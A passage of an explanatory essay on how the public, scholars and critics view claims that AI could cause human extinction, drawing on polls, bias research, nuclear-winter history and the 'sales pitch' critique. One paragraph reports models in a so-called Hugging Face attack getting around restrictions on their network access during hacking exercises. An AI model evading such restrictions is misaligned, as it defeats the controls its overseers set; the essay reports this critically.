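*US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports similar results from a 2023 survey. In it, 59% of American adults agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety had published that May, but 68% said that in daily life they worried at most a little about AI's possible harms.

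Some people probably don't mean what they tell pollsters, since ticking "likely" has no consequences for them and many respondents may never have thought about the question before. But the magazine's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. They could name only two issues, and the published result gives no date for the extinction they expected. They may also doubt that their vote would help. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which few people thought either main party had an advantage in handling AI.

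People also believe that other hazards could cause human extinction. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three of the most likely causes, 55% included nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. In a 2023 YouGov poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction each concerned more people than AI did. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

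Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In his poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but they did not oppose a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has advanced furthest. He compares the situation to abortion, where polls did not reveal how much ending the national right would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. If he is right, public belief that AI could cause extinction puts little pressure on politicians now, but a serious accident could quickly increase that pressure.

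None of the autumn polls repeated The Argument's question about priorities, so they can't show directly whether the September warnings changed those priorities. They do show wide support for caution. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The poll also found that 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico found more support for a halt, with 48% favouring a pause and 31% favouring continued development. Some who chose a pause might have preferred a slowdown if Politico had offered one.

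People can support a policy without making it a priority. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. They rated each aim separately, without having to choose between them.

Opinion had hardly moved where pollsters asked similar questions before and after September. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April. Quinnipiac found 53% in September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in October. This second comparison is weaker because 16% of Pew's respondents were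 not sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose an answer about speed. Neither question mentions extinction, so opinion on that could have shifted more. But there is no sign yet of a large change in what people expect from AI or want from politicians.

### What an hour of argument can do

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded.

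*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so the median could rise by 20 points if a few people moved up one range. 54 people kept the same answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

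Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

The results are weak evidence of what the wider public believes, because the audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

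The measured change may also be too large. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Some who answered both may have felt they ought to give a higher number after an hour of hearing about extinction, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares co-wrote the study of his own event, and it did not test whether the change lasted. Still, some people's estimates seem easy to change, at least briefly. The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, however, barely changed theirs in four months of debate.

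### Percentages and odds

The lowest answer in the Harvard survey was "under 5%", so people who thought the chance was 1 in a million had to choose the same answer as people who thought it was 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that how people express a probability can matter far more than this lower limit.

The 912 college graduates the institute surveyed alongside its tournament first answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn baby becomes US president. The respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" themselves.

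| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Percentage answer ÷ odds answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. The choice of format could reverse a policy decision. The $2 billion precaution described earlier was worth its price if the chance of extinction from AI was above 1 in 20,000. The public's estimate of 2% is 400 times that threshold and would justify the precaution, but its estimate of 1 in 30 million is 1,500 times too small to do so.

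The surveys differed in both format and examples, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. Reading about lightning and future presidents may have led people to think of extinction as a similarly remote event. A commenter on the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed separating the two effects by giving people the same unlikely examples as percentages, or by using odds with more ordinary examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

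Both formats can mislead. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think 1 in 700 is the larger risk because 700 is the larger number. Someone who made this mistake in the survey could write an enormous number to express great fear, when that number would mean a tiny probability. Percentages below 1% require decimals, which are awkward, so someone who means "almost impossible" may just write 1%. In the 2023 survey about the extinction statement, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was around 1%, but half of adults would have given 15% or more.

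The odds answer for extinction from all causes is about 1,500 times lower than Ord's estimate for natural causes alone, so it is no more trustworthy than the percentage. Most respondents probably had no number in mind before they were asked, and their answers then depended on how the question was worded. Polls that use words instead of numbers don't solve this problem, since a "moderate risk" could mean 1 in 10 to one person and 1 in 10,000 to another.

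Changes over time are easier to trust if a poll question's wording stays the same, because the format then distorts the answers equally each time. The 19-point rise among liberals in YouGov's polls is therefore better evidence about public opinion than any single figure for how many Americans fear extinction.

Another commenter on the institute's post asked whether the format might also affect experts' estimates. An employee of the institute replied that it should affect specialists and superforecasters less, because specialists had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters were more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If answering in odds lowered the specialists' 3% estimate for AI only tenfold, their estimate would be 0.3%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

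## Why does extinction attract both scholars and sensational coverage?

Few voters rank AI among their main concerns, yet Coxon's thread about extinction drew an enormous audience. Philosophers, climate modellers and whole research institutes also study the subject. Much the same features attract both audiences. The stakes for people could not be higher, because everyone would die. No experiment can settle the question, so scholars always have more to argue about, and a frightening claim can circulate for decades unrefuted. Extinction is also easy to picture, even for people who cannot follow a climate model.

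### How people judge the stakes

Parfit thought that going from near-extinction to extinction was far worse than going from peace to near-extinction, and guessed that most people would disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested that guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that immediately kills 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. With 8 billion people alive, 80% is 6.4 billion deaths and the remaining 20% is 1.6 billion.

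The table shows the share of participants who thought the gap between 80% and 100% was the larger one, counting only those who ranked no catastrophe best and the 100% catastrophe worst.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
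| Survival leads to a very long and much happier future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right that most people do not see extinction as uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget the long-term future. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad in the zebra and sterilisation versions, which make the immediate harm less upsetting, although the effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant in the American sample.

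Forgetfulness cannot be the whole explanation, because after the reminder, half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans still thought the first gap was larger. The reminder also did more than direct attention, because participants were also told that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe, which some people answering the plain version may have doubted.

The researchers also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the plain version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found the second gap larger. They may have chosen this cause because they already held that view, or learned it from others who work on the cause. Extinction therefore seems to alarm most of the public because of the deaths, and specialists because of the lost future as well.

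In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the importance people give to extinction depends on whether they compare it with other issues. When 185 Americans considered it on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

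The median American put the chance of human extinction within a century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. A 30% chance means 2.4 billion expected deaths. In one experiment, asking people to first consider a risk to a city of a million lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they still gave extinction about the same priority relative to other issues. Training them in expected value for 10 to 15 minutes did not change their priorities either.

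A headline usually presents extinction on its own, as the first of these questions did. Readers can be sincerely alarmed by it and still prefer that their government spend money on hospitals rather than on preventing it.

### Biases that push both ways

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes experiments on common errors of judgement and applies them to extinction. One such error is availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up study, researchers counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors correlated strongly with the coverage (0.85 and 0.89).

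The availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind, should lower people's estimates of extinction risk, since nobody remembers a human extinction. But it can raise their estimates of the risk from a particular cause that newspapers and films often show, such as hostile machines.

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and break off relations with the United States. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone.

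This bias raises estimates for vivid, detailed accounts of how humanity ends, and it can also inflate confidence in a detailed account of why everyone will be safe. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%. Extinction could have many causes, so people may overestimate the chance of each vivid scenario and still underestimate the total risk.

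Scope neglect affects how much people care about something rather than how likely they think it is. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. One explanation is that people pictured a single oil-soaked bird and based their answer on that image. Someone who pictures one ruined city may similarly feel little difference between a million deaths and eight billion.

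These biases push in different directions, so knowing about them is not enough to determine whether a published estimate is too high or too low. Yudkowsky mostly uses them to explain why people neglect extinction, but the conjunction fallacy is also a reason to distrust step-by-step accounts of an AI takeover, including those of his allies. He warns that any uncomfortable truth will seem to "match the pattern of at least one psychological error", so critics should find mistakes of fact before they attribute opposing views to bias.

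### The resemblance to religion

His warning also applies to the charge that fear of AI is religion in disguise. The best-known comparison comes from Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, longing for a new heavenly one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies fit to live there. Geraci finds the same elements in popular books on robotics and AI, whose writers resent the limits of the body and hope to escape them. His later paper, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces the belief that people will copy their minds into machines to the long influence of religious apocalypse on Western culture.

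The comparison fits hopeful futurists such as Ray Kurzweil much better than people who fear extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to be saved. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) nevertheless extends it to people who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity. The two stories have much in common up to the ending, because in both, a power far greater than ours arrives and ordinary history stops.

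Predictions of human extinction resemble religious stories about the end of the world, which may explain why they feel familiar and perhaps why they spread. The resemblance is not evidence that the predictions are false. The Book of Revelation describes a burning star falling from the sky, and an asteroid did hit Earth and leave the Chicxulub crater.

Critics also point to the long record of prophets who named a date for the end of the world and were wrong. The classic study is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. They infiltrated a small American group that expected a great flood on 21 December 1954, and reported that when no flood came, committed members began to seek converts with new energy. People often cite the book to suggest that doomsayers never learn from failed predictions. But in 2025 Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue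 that the group had sought converts before the date and that most members soon gave up the belief.

The record of failed prophecies also has an anthropic shadow, since only survivors can count the failures, but survival is still evidence. If 20 independent prophecies of extinction had each had a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of surviving them all would have been about one in a million. Survival is therefore strong evidence against confident prophecies. But if 20 independent warnings each gave a 1% chance of extinction, there would be an 82% chance of surviving them all even if every warning was accurate. Survival is therefore only weak evidence against such warnings, and weaker still when the danger is new.

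### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter shows that the same research can lead to both a serious scientific question and a sensational story. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning cities and forests could block much of the sunlight after a nuclear war. Carl Sagan and four colleagues then calculated the effect on temperatures in a paper usually called TTAPS, after their initials.

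*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes the main TTAPS scenario as a war with 5,000 megatons of explosions. In the model, land temperatures fell to −20°C about a month later and stayed below average for 300 days. The model was crude because its only dimension was height, so it could not show winds carrying warm air from the oceans to the land.

The public heard about nuclear winter before most scientists could read the research. Sagan described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on 30 October 1983, and the paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December. Fellman recalls in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* that the day after the *Parade* article, Sagan told scientists and reporters in Washington that he wished it were only a ghost story. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reports that the conference organisers had hired a public-relations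 agency in April. But almost 100 scientists had also examined the findings at a closed meeting that month, so Sagan had not bypassed expert criticism altogether.

The image of nuclear winter caught on at once. Resources' *Thoughts on Nuclear Winter* attributes this to its "stark simplicity and terribleness". Within eight years, researchers published eleven substantial studies of the climate after a nuclear war. Many found milder effects than the TTAPS study had. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had done important early work, decided that "nuclear autumn" was a better name, but they denied that this refuted the basic idea. In models from the early 1990s, average land temperatures still fell by 10 to 20°C.

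Critics accused Sagan of exaggerating. The physicist Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, called him a "propagandizer". *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes the physicist Richard Feynman as doubting that the TTAPS team knew "what they're talking about". Others had political objections. At a congressional hearing in March 1985, Sagan said he would give the Pentagon's report on nuclear winter a D, or perhaps a C minus. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*, the defence official Richard Perle replied that he had not heard "a word of science" from Sagan.

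Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, makes a more careful criticism, showing that the original papers repeatedly relied on assumptions that favoured the worst case. For example, a much-quoted scenario in which only 100 megatons caused a nuclear winter involved 1,000 bombs and a vast number of cities of just the right size. A companion paper led by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich, with Sagan among its authors, raised the possibility of human extinction, adding up many hazards without explaining how everyone would die. Martin points out that Tasmania, an island far from the likely targets, has hydroelectric power and many sheep to eat if a harvest fails.

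He finds similar habits among the critics. Some compared the smoke with volcanic dust, which absorbs much less sunlight, and none had built a model of their own.

### The dispute over soot

Research revived in 2007, when several veterans of the 1980s work began to model a smaller war between India and Pakistan. They found that it would cool the world by an average of 1.25°C for several years, and that a war between the United States and Russia would cool it by 7 to 8°C.

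In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, studied the climate effects of a hypothetical nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The team found only modest effects and no nuclear winter. University researchers had earlier used the same climate model and found cooling that reached 1.6°C after five years. The two groups disagreed mainly about how high the soot would rise. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but in the stratosphere it can stay for years. How much soot reaches the stratosphere depends on how much fuel a city contains and whether its fires merge into a firestorm. The university researchers objected that the fire in the Los Alamos study was not typical of a burning Indian or Pakistani city.

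A second weapons laboratory, Livermore, published a study in 2020. It found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than the university team had.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains the split largely by institutional interests. The weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that includes striking first, and that strategy is much less attractive if the smoke would also starve the attacker. Ross is right that incentives matter, but many of the university scientists openly support disarmament, so they have commitments too. Livermore's intermediate result also doesn't fit a simple split into two camps. Only better evidence about urban fires can show which soot estimate is right.

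Congress requested the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the choice of targets to the effect on harvests, and that existing models often can't predict how high the soot would rise. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027. None of this research indicates that human extinction is likely. The dispute is over whether a nuclear war would cause worldwide famine.

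### Sagan's rule

Sagan (1983) begins *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, by saying that apocalyptic predictions "require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence" than claims with lower stakes. His critics have often used this rule against him. Sagan then argues that the United States and the Soviet Union should cut their nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size.

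The better reason to demand stronger evidence for claims of catastrophe is that nobody can safely wait to see whether they are right, and people repeat frightening claims whether or not the evidence is good. Carl Sagan remarks that nobody could test the consequences of nuclear war by experiment, "at least not more than once". High stakes do not make a claim less likely to be true, so they don't justify the rule by themselves.

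Sagan had respectable evidence for cooling but poor evidence for extinction, by his own standard. He could point to half a dozen calculations by others that supported TTAPS, the 1983 nuclear winter paper. But many of the later studies assumed a certain amount of smoke high in the atmosphere, so they could confirm that smoke cools the Earth but not how much would get there, which is still the main point in dispute.

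The rule also doesn't specify what the evidence has to show. Martin observes that Sagan's side tried to show that the worst case was possible, while the critics wanted to know what was most likely. Both aims are reasonable. People can require strong evidence before believing a prediction and still take precautions on weaker evidence. For example, a 10% chance that a war would starve billions of people would not justify announcing that it will happen, but it would be an excellent reason to avoid the war.

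### From a hedge to a headline

The claim about extinction changed as it moved from scientific papers to a popular magazine. According to the TTAPS paper, cold, darkness and radioactivity "could pose a serious threat to human survivors". The companion paper concluded that extinction "cannot be excluded", but Martin finds this possibility only in the paper's summary and conclusion. Sagan (1983) admitted in *Nuclear Winter*, his article in *Parade*, that nobody knew how many megatons a real war would involve. The magazine's cover carried the question, "Would nuclear war be the end of the world?"

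Decades later, Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* summarises the article as a warning that even a smaller war "could destroy humanity as we know it". It also combines the sentences from the two scientific papers and attributes both to TTAPS. A reader would think that the climate model, which calculated only temperatures, had produced the warning of extinction.

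A statement that extinction "cannot be excluded" is easy to exaggerate because it is true of both a one-in-a-billion chance and a one-in-ten chance. A numerical estimate is almost as easy to exaggerate, since a headline has little room for the period or conditions attached to it. The Doomsday Clock avoids both problems by using a picture instead of an estimate, though readers may still mistake the picture for a measurement.

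Martin found that extreme claims about freezing and extinction received much more coverage than warnings about the limits of the models. He blames some of the researchers as well as journalists' preference for alarming news. These researchers promoted the story energetically and did much less to correct exaggerated reports of it. They wanted attention for political reasons, and AI companies may want it for commercial reasons.

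Exaggeration often starts before a journalist is involved. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared British health news with the university press releases it was based on. When a press release exaggerated its advice to readers, 58% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. Health advice is a very different subject from extinction, and the study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, but it suggests that researchers can do a good deal to limit exaggerated coverage of their work.

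### Keeping a distance from doomsayers

Researchers who want to be taken seriously usually try not to sound like prophets. They give ranges instead of dates, publish their assumptions and say what would change their minds. Some, like the RAND team that studied AI, decline to give a probability at all. The National Academies committee went further and ran no models, did not say how any particular war would affect the climate, and mostly avoided judging which studies were more credible. It asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

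This is good advice for estimating what a typical nuclear war would do. Researchers who took it too far would ignore extinction, because extinction is an extreme case of almost every hazard. Leaving it out to seem sober is also an error, though one less likely to attract press coverage.

Scientists can also claim detachment to discredit their opponents. Ross complains that researchers at the weapons laboratories call their university colleagues "the nuclear winter community", as if only the university side had a cause. Martin found that in the 1980s, supporters and critics of the nuclear winter theory both presented their own position as science and their opponents' as politics. A calm tone, like an alarming one, is poor evidence of whose soot estimates are right.

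## Are warnings of AI extinction a sales pitch or a distraction?

When people who work at AI companies warn that their products might kill everyone, many listeners suspect an ulterior motive. Critics make three charges, often in the same article: that the people giving the warnings don't believe them, that the warnings help AI companies whether or not they are sincere, and that they distract from harm AI is already doing. Any one could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

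| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings are insincere | People who warn in public say in private that they see no danger | People give up money or power because of the danger |
| The warnings help AI companies | Investment, sales or favourable laws increase because of them | They lead to lost customers, lawsuits or strict laws |
| The warnings distract from present harms | Present harms get less coverage, money or lawmaking than they otherwise would | Attention to present harms holds steady or grows because of them |

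A warning can be sincere and also benefit the person who gives it. A dentist who warns a patient about gum disease may believe the warning, be right, and earn money from the treatment.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts inflated claims about a technology's power and spreads them by criticizing the technology. Under this definition, the critic need not be dishonest or work for the company behind the technology.

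The sales-pitch argument also applies to warnings about present harms. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* recalls the alarm over disinformation on Facebook, when some people blamed the firm Cambridge Analytica for Brexit. The journalist Joseph Bernstein argued that such alarm "supports Facebook's sales pitch", presumably because advertisers want a platform that can change minds. Brian Merchant made a similar charge against OpenAI in the Los Angeles Times, saying that a company selling "fearsome power" needn't worry about scaring off customers.

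In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), also published as *The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026), Richard Seymour applies Vinsel's term to the September 2026 warnings. He says he doesn't doubt Coxon's or Hubinger's good faith, but argues that the danger becomes a reason to build. If conscientious developers hold back, the reasoning goes, worse ones will build the same systems without constraints. He adds that apocalyptic claims haven't hurt the companies' market value, and cites internal reports that put Anthropic's at $965 billion.

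Seymour also thinks the argument for extinction confuses two meanings of "goal". He writes that a language model is a fixed mathematical function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may describe its regular behaviour as pursuing a goal, but in his view they are wrong to treat that goal as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

This matters less than Seymour suggests, because the danger depends on what a system does. A chess program protects its king even though it wants nothing. Seymour concedes that people can predict AI behaviour well under tested conditions by attributing goals to the system. He would do better to ask whether those predictions would hold for much more capable systems in new conditions.

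He is less convincing on the Hugging Face attack, where he says that "nothing went rogue" because OpenAI had relaxed the models' refusals and equipped them for hacking exercises. By his own account, the models also got around restrictions on their network access. Careless testing helps explain how that happened, but it doesn't mean the models were obeying instructions.

### Do the people giving the warnings believe them?

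*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique of recent extinction claims, traces the argument that AI could wipe out humanity to Good in 1965 and Bostrom in 2014. OpenAI began in 2015 and Anthropic later, so neither company invented the idea to sell a product. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, nevertheless calls extinction a story imposed by the industry, although he too mentions the earlier warnings of Bostrom and Hawking. He suggests that technology companies promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it, which would be self-deception rather than lying.

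The idea that AI could cause human extinction is old, but it could still work as advertising now. Seymour points out that fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI, so the AI companies grew partly out of this worry.

Academics with no AI company to promote also worry about extinction. Schneier (2023) writes that Hinton, Bengio and others worried about AI "mean the words they use", but complains that a powerful technology elite amplifies them. Academics can still gain attention and research money from a frightening subject, and people who made fortunes in technology have funded much of the field. But a professor usually has much less at stake than a founder selling shares.

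Several employees have resigned. Doyle lists Hinton, Leike and Sharma, all of whom left before Coxon did. Leike said that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which doesn't seem like an attempt to promote the company. Most employees who share the fear have stayed, which could be because they think they can do more good inside or because they like the salary.

If the warnings were a sales pitch, they should sound more alarming in public than in private. But Coxon said that executives chose milder words for the press than they used in private. Newport quotes another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both are insiders' descriptions of what other people think. Internal messages disclosed in a court case would be better evidence.

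Evidence about researchers also may not apply to their employers. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode distinguishes engineers who have frightened themselves from executives who want to make their software look more capable and to influence the laws that govern it. In *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, Olson (2026) observed in April that executives who once talked about threats to civilisation were now talking about job losses. Job losses make a better sales pitch, since an employer might pay for software that replaces staff. This shift is some evidence of salesmanship, though fast progress in automating work would also explain it.

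### Do the warnings help AI companies?

Anthropic's valuation shows that its warnings haven't driven investors away, but it doesn't show that the warnings attracted them, because better products would also raise the company's value. Meta spent heavily on AI while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was dismissing the danger, so a company can evidently fund AI without warning of extinction. A proper test would compare how investors and customers respond to companies that warn and companies that don't.

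The timing of the warnings still looks suspicious to many critics. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, sets the company's claims about averting an apocalypse beside its trillion-dollar share offering. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull The Plug, complains that he can't tell whether a new catastrophe is real or "an IPO lurks around the corner". Some of the warnings have a more ordinary explanation, because American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose serious risks.

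Companies might also gain from regulation. Jones raises the possibility of regulatory capture, in which a company supports rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Checking for this would require looking at which rules a company supports and whom they burden. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, and a large company trying to burden small ones would not choose that rule. A large company could still prefer a mild law to a strict one.

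The warnings have also created risks for the companies. Nonprofit groups have quoted them in a lawsuit seeking to stop frontier AI development, and members of Congress have proposed a ban. Either could cost the companies far more than free publicity is worth, but neither has restricted them so far.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus describes another possible harm. Amodei resisted letting the US government use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Marcus says Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to OpenAI, which signed a weaker contract. He suspects that officials were so aggressive partly because people worried about AI had told them it would change the world. If he is right, the hype helped OpenAI, hurt Anthropic, and made the technology harder to restrain.

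### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind general AI

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, the historian of extinction, locate the problem in the companies' philosophy more than in their marketing. Their 2024 paper asks why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They trace the goal to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, after the initials:

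- transhumanism
- extropianism, an optimistic form of transhumanism that seeks to overcome ageing and death
- singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman AI will abruptly transform the world
- modern cosmism, which looks forward to people merging with technology and spreading through space
- rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to better reasoning, in which Yudkowsky is a leading figure
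- effective altruism
- longtermism

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the paper argues that the values behind AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement. It also argues that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps their makers evade accountability. Torres also argues that people who fear AGI and people who want to speed it up have "more or less identical" visions of the future. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres would rather developers built well-scoped systems, each designed for a defined purpose.

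This history helps explain why some founders wanted superhuman AI, but it explains less about the industry as a whole. Even Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which is sympathetic to the paper, notes that many AI researchers don't know these ideologies. Money is a simpler motive, and the AI Now Institute points to an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that treats AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits.

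Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It does little to predict someone's position on AI policy, since it covers both people who want to build superintelligence and people who want to ban it. The origin of a belief also can't settle whether it is true. Cremer and Kemp criticised much of the same philosophy but still wanted research on human extinction.

### Experiments on distraction

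Linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna argued in 2023 that warnings of human extinction distract from harms AI was already helping to cause. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography among these harms. Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) had already said that vivid stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues.

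Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens in people's minds. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants:

- 3,000 Americans in February 2024
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May 2024
- 4,800 Americans in June 2024

One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Across the three studies, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

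The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group in the third study, people rated those harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result does suggest some distraction. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third study was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. It found a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. Given its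 figures, a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Some distraction is therefore possible, but probably not much.

Gilardi concluded that the debate "shouldn't be ‘either-or’", according to the University of Zurich. That is reasonable advice about attitudes, since people can add a second worry without giving up the first. But the participants answered soon after reading a handful of headlines, and a front page, a research budget or a parliamentary timetable has less room for a second concern than a person does.

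### Newspapers, research and laws

Suppose a legislature holds eight hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings it holds 16, ten about present harms and six about extinction. The number of hearings on present harms has risen from eight to ten, even though they are a smaller share of the total. To tell whether the warnings distracted the legislature from present harms, we would also need to know how many hearings it would have held on them without the warnings.

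The available evidence on institutions is mostly anecdotal. Critics complained that the 2023 pause letter put imagined apocalypses ahead of problems such as racist and sexist bias, although the letter also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs. Reuters reported their complaint, according to New Lines Magazine, so the warning also brought some publicity to people concerned about present harms.

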